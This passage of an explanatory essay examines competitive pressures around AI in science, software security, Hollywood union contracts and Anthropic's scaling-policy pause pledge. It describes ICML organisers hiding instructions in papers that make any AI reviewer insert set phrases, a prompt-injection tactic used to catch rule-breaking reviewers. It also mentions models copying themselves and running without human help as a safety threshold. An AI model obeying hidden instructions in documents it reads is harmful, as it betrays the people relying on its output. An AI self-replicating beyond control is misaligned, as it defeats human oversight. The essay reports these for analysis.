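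| | B checks | B skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A skips checks | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Skipping pays better whatever the other does, as adopting did for the two translation agencies. Hila's account of how a whole group gets there runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientist starts out cautious. After each use, she adjusts how much she checks according to how far she trusts the system, how many errors she has noticed and how tiresome checking is.
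2. The answers are fluent and mostly right, so she trusts them more and checks less. Because she checks less, she notices fewer errors, and her trust goes on rising.
3. Her colleagues see her papers but not her checking. Careful and careless work look alike, and the careless work comes out sooner.
4. Some colleagues copy her at once, others only when many people have. Each one who joins may tip the next, as dancers do at a party where nobody wants to be first.
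5. Once most people skip checks, those who still check are slower than nearly everybody they compete with, and even people who dislike the practice give in.

Errors then pile up and people lose the ability to spot them, much as the Turkish students learned less when a chatbot did their practice problems. Hila argues that this need not bring the group back. The benefit of skipping checks when *n* people do it is

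*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort it takes, and *rn* is the convenience of working the way everyone else does. Suppose a checked paper has a quality of 12 and takes four weeks, or 3 a week, while an unchecked one has a quality of 10 and takes two weeks, or 5 a week. If quality falls to 7 as the practice spreads, skipping the check still yields 3.5 a week, plus whatever *rn* adds, so nobody has a reason to go back to checking even though papers have become much worse.

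In this formula, though, the scientists are still better off than when they all checked. The loss falls on readers, patients and anyone who builds on the results. Hila assumes, in ordering the payoffs, that mutual carelessness is worse for the scientists too. The model is not based on data, and it allows other outcomes, such as a lasting minority who insist on checking. Cooperation is easier for small groups in the model. If the members of a laboratory would all rather disclose their use of AI and keep a record of sources, they are in an assurance game, and talking about it may be enough to get them to do so.

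Scientists who use AI still check its output. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. The average time saved was just under seven hours a week, though Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that this average covers only those who reported a net saving. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

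A tenth of seven saved hours is 42 minutes, and a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. Whether that is enough depends on the work, and the survey doesn't measure it. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, but people can also check answers outside the chat.

The survey also suggests a limit to how far AI users can pull ahead. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a protein has to be made and tested in a living system. A biologist without AI may therefore have fewer ideas than her rivals and still run as many experiments. Respondents also reported a tilt towards safer questions, which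 is consistent with the worry that research is narrowing. The respondents came from online panels that may over-represent keen users of AI, and the companies behind the survey sell AI.

### Caps, bans and fees

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science funders is how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Some funders, archives and conferences have begun to limit what scientists may submit.

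In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, announced a cap of six applications per investigator per calendar year. It reported that AI had let some investigators submit more than 40 in a single round. The cap took effect that September and applies to everyone who leads an application, including each joint leader. Only training and conference grants are exempt. The NIH can easily find breaches because it receives every application and each one names its leaders.

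The cap suits a competition for rank because it limits everyone equally. But few investigators ever came close to submitting six applications. Those who used to submit two could triple their output and still comply, so the cap prevents only the worst excesses, and the race can continue. Writing an application has also become much quicker, while reviewing one has not, because NIH has barred its reviewers from using generative AI since 2023.

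The same notice told applicants that NIH would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be their own original ideas. This rule is far harder to enforce than a limit on the number of applications. NIH said it would use detection software, and that it could refer a case for misconduct or end the grant if it found a breach after making an award. Detectors make mistakes, and they are unlikely to catch an applicant who rewrites the text.

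The archive arXiv acted against a narrower problem, the volume of review articles submitted to its computer science section. The section's volunteer moderators had been receiving hundreds a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. In October 2025, the section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and the moderators decide what counts as a review. The rule applies only to computer science, and an author can try to get round it by adding a small experiment and calling the result research.

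arXiv has since gone further. From January 2026, a university email address was no longer enough for a first-time author, who also needed an endorsement from an established one. Later in the year, the section's chair, Thomas Dietterich, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that they did not check what an AI wrote, such as invented references or a chatbot's stray remarks. This penalty falls on skipping checks and leaves careful users alone, which is what Hila's dilemma calls for. But it catches only the clumsiest. If skipping checks gains an author 1, as in the table, and moderators detect one case in 20, the penalty has to cost more than 20 to deter it.

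Conferences have an advantage in policing reviewers, who are often also authors and can have their own papers rejected. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had some of its 2026 reviewers agree not to use AI. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers telling any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They caught 506 reviewers this way and rejected 497 of those reviewers' own papers. The method catches only people who give a chatbot the whole file, and it will work less well now that it is widely known. AI reviews were common where the rules were looser. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI.

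A submission fee is closer to the tax on automation that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose for layoffs. For 2026, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence introduced a charge of $100 per paper, waived if none of its authors had another submission there. The charge depends only on author lists, so nobody has to detect AI use. But if a paper takes 15 hours to review, $100 works out to less than $7 an hour, and a well-funded laboratory can easily afford it.

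Committees could also stop rewarding volume. In 2010, Germany's main research funder, the DFG, began to limit how many publications applicants could list, in some cases to five. Under that limit, a sixth paper helps an applicant only if it is better than one of the five, so there is less reason to write it, with or without AI. However, the committee has to read the five papers, and time for reading has become scarce.

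## Software security: defenders facing attackers who use AI

Even if every defender agreed to do without AI, attackers would go on using it. A research funder can reject applicants who break its rules, but software maintainers have no such power over the criminals and foreign spies who attack their software.

### How AI changes the search for flaws

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something it shouldn't, such as hand over a customer database. Finding one used to take an expert days or weeks of reading. An AI system can read the code, guess where a mistake might be and test the guess, and its owner can run many copies at once. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*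 (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Attackers and defenders can search the same code with the same models. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Before AI, its maintainers (the people who look after the code) fix ten, and attackers find 5% of the other 90. With AI, attackers find half of the flaws left unfixed.

| | Flaws fixed | Flaws attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 10 | 4.5 |
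| Only attackers use AI | 10 | 45 |
| Both use AI, but repairs fall behind | 25 | 37.5 |
| Both use AI, and maintainers fix most flaws | 80 | 10 |
| Both use AI, and maintainers fix nearly all | 95 | 2.5 |

Maintainers who don't use AI do worst, because they leave the most flaws for attackers to find first. But to be safer than they were before AI, maintainers have to fix more than 91 of the 100 flaws. These figures are invented, and they assume that attackers find the remaining flaws at random. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so maintainers could fix fewer and still be safer than before.

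### More flaws on record, about as many quick attacks

Public catalogues had added 93,450 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 9 November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. VulnCheck had put the total for all of 2025 at more than 40,000, according to Miravi's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from AI. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identifies only 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, though finders don't have to say what tools they used. Attackers had used 14 of those flaws.

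Attacks have grown more slowly. The same report lists 495 flaws that attackers were first known to use in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number recorded in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Because the total is growing, attacks can increase even as this share falls, so the counts are more informative. VulnCheck found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The security company Rapid7 counted 40 newly exploited flaws in the second quarter, roughly as many as a year before, although the number of serious new flaws had doubled to 8,539.

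Attackers seem to be getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity thinks frontier AI has so far been more likely to help defenders. The figures can't fully settle this because they leave out unnoticed attacks.

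Tests suggest that attackers could soon do much more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, measures the length of security tasks that a model can complete alone four times out of five, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have since beaten its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

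However, nobody defends these simulated networks, and according to AISI's trends report, they also lack defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. A company with a good security team might stop such an attack, but many small firms have nobody watching their networks either. On real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the OpenAI model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none in the most difficult category.

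### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that an outside audit pointed to a weakness in the language in 2024. The developers knew of no way to use the weakness to take over a server, and every fix they considered might have broken other software. Their security team worked by consensus, and the repair stalled and restarted for months.

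AI-assisted researchers then turned the old bug into a working attack in about two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The security firm Calif was auditing PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a project that OpenAI funded, and it reported the danger on 11 August 2026. Google's Wiz team found the same problem independently some weeks later, using models from both Google and OpenAI. There were two flaws, and either could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections in confidence, as OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes. They planned to release the fix on 21 October, but the secret got out first:

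- **17 October:** A decoy server belonging to Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws, according to a statement that Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them.
- **19 October:** Rumours began to spread on social media. A forum user had broken the embargo by accident, as Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack at work.
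- **20 October:** The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, disclosed the flaws a day early. Supposed attack programs circulated that evening, but the foundation found none that worked.
- **21 October:** Chainguard, a security firm that had received the fix in advance, published software containing it before the agreed time. The official fix followed that afternoon.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that cybersecurity agencies in Britain and the EU advised organisations to take systems offline. Companies and governments shut down hundreds of websites.

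Attack attempts soon ran into the millions (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*), but few are known to have succeeded. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded 209,276 attempts by 28 October, of which two worked, both against GreyNoise's own decoys. The most serious known case is a campaign that the security firm Dream uncovered on 25 October. The attackers, apparently Chinese and using AI, took over 25 servers, some of them in a network linked to the US government. Tsai passes on one explanation for the low number of victims, which is that the attack works well against a quiet test server, but other visitors' requests disrupt it on a busy one.

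### Who had the advantage?

OpenAI calls the episode a "Defender's Window", a period when defenders can find flaws before criminals do. The timing partly supports this. Maintainers had the report for 67 days before the first known attack attempt, and they released a fix four days after that attempt. But Calif used only models already on general sale and thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, so a skilled attacker could have done the same work that summer. Several teams also found the same flaws within weeks, which suggests that leaving them alone would have been risky.

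One could draw the opposite lesson, because AI-assisted defenders arguably created part of the emergency they then dealt with. The weakness had apparently harmed nobody for two years, and the researchers who proved it dangerous also produced the video that sped up work on attacks. That would be a good reason for defenders not to look for weaknesses if attackers weren't looking either.

PHP's complexity also made the flaws harder to repair than to find. They were in code that runs on nearly every request to a PHP site, so a hasty fix could have broken many of them. An attacker needs only one way in and doesn't have to keep the sites working.

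Once the fix was out, defenders who could update within hours were safe from these two flaws, but everyone else was more exposed than before, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaws. The networking company Cisco estimates that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the fix, Greig reports, and a separate scan found at least 758,000 internet addresses running PHP versions too old to receive fixes.

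Chainguard's early release suggests a possible trap among defenders. A distributor that publishes a fix early protects its own customers a few hours sooner but exposes everyone else's. If all distributors did this, maintainers would stop giving them advance notice, and all their customers would be worse off. Chainguard did not answer requests for comment, so its motives are unknown. However, such a breach is easy to see, so the chance of detection in Dasdan's condition for lasting cooperation is close to 1 here. Maintainers can also punish the offender by leaving it out next time. OpenAI's plan for future cases also lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

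### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Cisco, access to its AI model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything comparable. By 22 May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, the company extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations, subject to the entry conditions in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, it merged the scheme with another programme and created three tiers of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

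Finding soon outran fixing. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. VulnCheck compares two versions of it:

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Over those eight weeks, the ledger gained about 215 findings a day and one fix every three or four days. VulnCheck calls the result "a staggering failure".

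Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is somewhat unfair, because most of the findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. By October, Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 findings by hand. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that maintainers had received 4,866 findings besides the 217 they had fixed. They had therefore fixed about 4% of what they received, which is still poor. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the count also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Those fixes may be Glasswing's main benefit, but outsiders can't measure them.

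VulnCheck takes the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many of the duplicates repeated the company's own earlier findings. If so, the jump is weak evidence of how quickly attackers might find the same flaws. VulnCheck also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 recorded flaws it credits to Anthropic, and suggests that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers should not be able to use a flaw that defenders fix in time, so the number would also be low if the programme were succeeding.

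The complaint that mistaken reports take up maintainers' time is harder to answer. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had nine left to assess. One project may not be typical, but each mistaken report takes little effort to send and uses up a maintainer's afternoon, much as surplus papers take up reviewers' time.

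Anthropic had already conceded much of this. It said in its May update that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. In October it launched a free, opt-in scanning service for open-source projects. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers, though projects that lack the time can decline.

### Those outside the schemes

Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers get similar models. In AISI's 2025 tests, the best models that anyone could download were six to ten months behind the leading models, and the gap has narrowed since. With the same lag, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that past gaps don't predict whether downloadable models will reproduce Mythos's jump in ability. Partners that joined in June had a head start two months shorter than the first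 group's, and organisations outside the scheme had to rely on models that attackers could also buy. Slower development, which rival developers tried to agree on in 2026, would give everyone more time to fix vulnerabilities.

OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its own security programme for defenders with few resources. This access helps them find flaws, but PHP had a greater shortage of developers who understood the core of the language and had time to repair it. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the PHP Foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for the language's security. Every company gains from a safer PHP whether or not it pays, which is the problem Olson described.

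A dental practice that has never used AI is not necessarily falling behind, because it benefits when its suppliers use AI to search their code for flaws, as long as it installs their updates. If its software no longer gets updates, it misses that benefit, and replacing the software would probably help it more than using AI itself.

### Competition without a trap

Defenders benefit from adopting AI, and holding back becomes more dangerous as attackers adopt it. But a multi-polar trap also requires that the rivals would prefer for everyone to hold back, and here they wouldn't. If all the maintainers in the example held back, attackers would find 45 flaws instead of ten, so a pact among defenders not to use AI would help only the attackers.

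Defenders might still wish that nobody had AI. If they fix 80 flaws, attackers find more than twice as many as before AI, and defenders also have to pay for the searching, so they are in an arms race they cannot leave. If they fix 95, they are safer than before and face ordinary competitive pressure. The steady number of quick attacks in 2026 suggests that defenders have roughly kept up so far, but with repairs lagging this badly, the better outcome is far from certain.

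Defenders can harm one another by diverting attacks. If a bank improves its security, criminals may turn to a weaker bank, so part of the first bank's gain is the second's loss, as with the two translation agencies. Repairs to shared software help other defenders, because a flaw fixed in PHP is fixed for every site that updates. Since most of the benefit goes to others, companies are likely to do too little of this work. The remedy is a subsidy, the reverse of the layoff model's tax on automation, and it would probably do the most good if it paid for repairs.

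## Film and television writers and actors: limits on AI set by contract

American screenwriters and actors can negotiate with the studios that might replace them with AI, and since 2023 their unions have negotiated limits on its use that bind most of the industry. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents writers, and SAG-AFTRA about 160,000 actors and other performers.

### One contract for nearly every studio

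The studios bargain as a group through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Under this arrangement, called sector-wide bargaining, companies from Amazon Studios and Paramount Pictures down to tiny production firms all accept the same minimum terms in the writers' contract (WGA, 2026).

It can give rivals like the two translation agencies what a mere promise could not, a penalty larger than the gain from breaking ranks. If their translators had belonged to one union and both agencies had signed its contract, neither agency would have needed to trust the other. (Competition law makes it risky for studios to agree such terms among themselves, but American law largely exempts terms that employers agree with a union.)

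The contracts also protect union members from one another. An actor who refuses to let a studio copy her face may lose the part to someone who agrees, and a writer who will polish machine drafts for half the usual fee can take work from one who won't. All of them might prefer that nobody accepted such terms, yet each has a reason to accept. Common rules and minimum rates remove much of the pressure to do so.

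So the trap mainly affected the writers and actors. The studios may have been happy for all of them to use AI freely, and the unions won their first AI terms only after long strikes in 2023.

### What the writers' contract does

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the WGA entered the 2023 talks demanding that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not treat AI output as source material, and that nobody train AI on members' work. The guild won the first two demands. On the third, it only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids such training, according to its summary (WGA, 2023).

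The terms the Writers Guild of America (WGA) won limit AI scripts through pay and credit rather than a ban. Text from an AI does not count as a writer's work. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that a studio which gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay must therefore treat her as the first writer. The AI draft does not reduce her credit. Suppose a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite $60,000. Without the rule, a studio could generate the draft for almost nothing, pay for a rewrite and save about $40,000. Under the rule, it owes her the full $100,000, so it has little to gain by generating the draft.

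Studios must also tell writers if any material they provide came from AI, and they cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT. A writer may choose to use one if the company consents, which leaves some room for a race among writers. Minimum rates limit how far members can undercut each other on price, but someone who drafts with AI can still deliver in two weeks what takes a colleague six. Some may use AI without asking, and it may not be detectable in the finished script.

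Studios also have their own reason to keep people involved. Abramovitch, a lawyer, points out that most countries require a human author for copyright, so a studio that filmed an unedited script written by AI might not be able to stop others from copying it. Studios might therefore keep some limits on AI even without the contract.

### Copies of actors, and actors who never existed

The actors' contract distinguishes a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's face or voice, from a synthetic performer, which resembles nobody in particular. The 2023 rules on replicas were much stricter than those on synthetic performers.

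According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, a producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning her to make a digital replica, or tell her when she is hired if the scan is less than 48 hours away. With few exceptions, the producer also needs her consent to each use of the replica and must describe the use in reasonable detail. She has to sign or initial the consent separately, so the producer can't hide it in the small print. Producers cannot use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring them.

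But a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a scan. SAG-AFTRA replies that producers were already requiring scans, only less openly. That is fair, but it shows the weakness of individual consent. If most actors agree to be scanned, the few who refuse will lose parts, so competition among actors can weaken the protection. A minimum payment is harder to weaken because no actor can waive it to get the job.

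For synthetic performers, the 2023 contract required only that producers notify the union and bargain with it. The union conceded that without that clause, nothing would have stopped producers from replacing actors altogether.

Video game performers got their own terms in July 2025, after a strike of nearly a year. They approved the contract with 95% in favor, and its signatories include Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*. A company that generates new dialogue from a performer's voice has to pay for each line, defined as roughly ten words. For most uses, the company cannot get consent for future games when it first hires a performer and has to ask later, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. This makes refusal safer, since the performer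 already has the first job. Ordinary production tools, such as noise reduction and character animation, need no consent.

According to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), companies may also make replicas from material recorded outside the contract, or by prompting an AI system with a performer's name. The contract leaves the pay for these to free negotiation between the two sides. Most uses still need consent.

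The 2025 contract for commercials does the most to raise the price of using AI. An advertiser that generates a performance from a replica owes one and a half times the normal session fee, plus the usual charges for running the advertisement, according to SAG-AFTRA. Like the tax on automation in the layoff model, this makes AI worth using only where it has some benefit other than saving on pay. The contract also forbids companies to train AI on performers' data without consent, a ban the film and television unions have not won.

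### The contracts of 2026

The writers' new contract keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one duty for studios, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. A studio that licenses scripts for AI training must notify the guild in writing and, if asked, discuss the deal, including any payment to writers, but the guild cannot veto it. The duty applies only when the studio is paid, the buyer is an unaffiliated company, and the AI system is commercial and open to the public. A studio that trains its own model on its old scripts need not send this notice, though the guild can raise the matter at the meetings on AI that it may call at least twice a year.

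The actors got more. The changes below come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), with the earlier rules partly from the union's own answers to members:

| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Status unclear | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Replica made independently of the production | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least a day performer's rate, and repeat fees where a human would earn them |
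| Replica that dubs an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
| Replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented to that use | Forbidden where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Must also bring "significant additional value" |
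| Selling performances to train a public AI system | No express rule | Notice and discussion |

The test for synthetic performers requires the producer to show that the synthetic adds something a replica of a real actor could not. RedShark News reports that union leaders expect this to confine synthetics to a few unusual cases. But arbitrators would have to interpret the word "significant", and the producers' commitment is only that they do not *intend* to use synthetics otherwise.

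The strike rule may matter more in the long run. A strike is the unions' heaviest penalty, and it works because it stops filming. If a studio could finish its series with copies of the strikers, it would lose much less from a strike, and every other promise in the contract would be worth less. Video game performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. The actors' rule, as the agents summarise it, covers only replicas.

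Voice actors in animation had already closed a different gap, which concerned non-human characters. The live-action wording covered only human roles, so under it a producer could have given a talking dog a synthetic voice without telling anyone. SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* reports that the union removed that condition, so producers must give notice and bargain whenever a synthetic voice replaces an actor. Members ratified successor contracts in October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

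None of the main 2026 contracts required a strike. The actors' deal passed with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). However, Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that only about 19% of eligible members voted. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, credited the studios with coming to the talks in a different frame of mind, according to France 24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026).

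### Catching a breach

If a studio breaks the AI terms, the union can file a grievance and take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept. Whether this deters studios depends on the size of the award. Suppose a synthetic performer saves a studio $80,000 on a role that would have paid an actor $100,000, and the union discovers half of all such cases. If the arbitrator awards only the actor's lost pay, the studio expects to lose $50,000 by cheating, which leaves it $30,000 better off. An award would have to exceed $160,000 to deter it. The 2026 contract explicitly lets the union seek more than the actor's pay, which earlier terms did not, but arbitrators will decide how much more.

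AI use is easiest to detect when it replaces someone on screen, though a synthetic face in a crowd would be much easier to hide than a synthetic lead actor. To detect AI use in scripts, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) depends on studios' disclosures and writers' complaints. Video game companies must report which characters used digital replicas, and how they calculated the pay, within 90 days of a game's release. Film studios share their AI plans with the WGA under confidentiality agreements, so union members and rival studios may not learn what a company is doing.

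No decided arbitration under the AI terms for Hollywood writers or actors seems to be public. The best-known dispute involved the video game Fortnite, which gave Darth Vader an AI voice modelled on the late James Earl Jones, who had reportedly signed over the rights. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for labour disputes, against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Fortnite's owner, Epic Games. The union did not object to the use of Jones's voice. As Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* explains, its complaint was that the company had neither notified it nor bargained with it. Other actors used to imitate Vader's voice in games, and Jones's consent did not protect their work. The outcome of the charge is unclear.

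An arbitrator ruled that POLITICO broke two promises to its journalists, to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools and to keep human oversight of their work, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*. One of the tools wrote live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention, and the union announced its victory in December 2025, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The ruling shows that specific terms on AI can be enforced. But it came more than a year after the convention, a long time for a technology that improves every few months.

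### Jobs and costs so far

Screenwriters have lost work in recent years. The WGA attributes this to the industry's contraction and does not name AI as a cause. The directors' union, the DGA, lists declining production and the rise of AI as separate concerns in *A 2026 Negotiations Update* (2026). Neither account shows whether the AI terms have saved any jobs. This is hard to measure because few large American studios are outside the contracts and available for comparison.

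If the first AI terms had badly hurt the studios, they would presumably have tried to weaken them in 2026. Instead they accepted more and proposed that the actors' contract run for four years rather than three. AMPTP praised "important safeguards for their work" after the writers' vote and welcomed "greater stability" at the end of the spring talks, though public congratulations are a poor guide to what companies want. The limits may also have hurt the studios little so far because a company loses little by promising not to use a technology that doesn't yet work well. In its answers to members about the 2023 deal, SAG-AFTRA said it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers.

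### Competitors who never signed

One can argue that such limits raise costs and drive work away, although the AMPTP did not argue this in its statements on the 2026 contracts. Suppose a film costs 100 under the contract and would cost 70 with unrestricted AI. While every competitor pays 100, no studio loses business by complying. Once a foreign studio or an AI company can make a similar film for 70, the studios bound by the contract have to accept lower profits, make fewer films or move work to places it does not cover. In the layoff model, firms outside a pact did better than its members, and the same could happen here.

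SAG-AFTRA largely accepts that those who hold back on AI are outcompeted. Some members on the picket lines had called for a ban on AI, but the union told them this could backfire because it cannot control companies with which it has no bargaining relationship. It chose instead to require consent and payment. Studios can still use AI where it adds a lot, so they have less reason to leave the contract than they would under a ban.

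Both unions also forbid members to work for producers that haven't signed the union's contract. A producer that wants a famous actor or an experienced writer therefore has to accept the terms. The rule doesn't constrain producers that need neither, and AI makes such producers more common.

Unions can also sign agreements with AI companies. SAG-AFTRA reached one with Replica Studios, which makes AI voices, and Crabtree-Ireland and Elmaleh told members that the agreement's protections matched or exceeded the AI terms for film and television. The agreement helps performers who license their voices through Replica, but it does not stop other suppliers from selling synthetic voices that are not any real person's.

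Some of the competition already comes from neighboring forms of entertainment. The studios' contract barely covers micro-dramas, which are short serials filmed upright for phones. If an AMPTP company makes one now, looser rules with negotiable rates apply. If it starts making them on more than an experimental scale, the union may ask for talks, but if those fail, the union can only publish advice to performers. According to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, Epic Games introduced a feature in April 2026 that lets people who build their own worlds in Fortnite add characters that talk using AI. Few amateur designers would have hired a cast, so most of these characters probably replace no actor. But they compete with professional work for people's time, much as AI pictures drew attention away from illustrators on Pixiv.

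Companies that have signed can also avoid one contract by using another. Michigan Public (2025) reported that during the video game strike, the union negotiator Sarah Elmaleh described casting notices that used the commercials contract for what was really a game.

The law firm Jackson Lewis tells employers to expect AI to stay central in future bargaining. The writers' contract expires in May 2030 and the actors' in June. If audiences have accepted synthetic casts by then, a strike will put less pressure on the studios than it did in 2023, whatever the rules on replicas. If producers outside the contracts succeed with synthetic casts before the studios do, the studios may ask for looser terms, and the unions would have to weigh their members' pay against the risk that the studios lose the work.

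## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and why it was withdrawn

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger AI models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models. Unlike the Hollywood unions' limits on AI, which apply to nearly every large studio, the promise applied only to Anthropic. The company withdrew it in February 2026, arguing that a developer that stops alone could leave the world less safe.

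### The promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of somebody deliberately causing a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

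Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its systems secure enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing one, it had to have experts try, and fail, to get dangerous help from the model. The company would also test its models for warning signs at least once for every fourfold increase in the effective computing power used to train them. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, training had to stop.

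Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it also argued that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own, because that reasoning leads to a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as it could.

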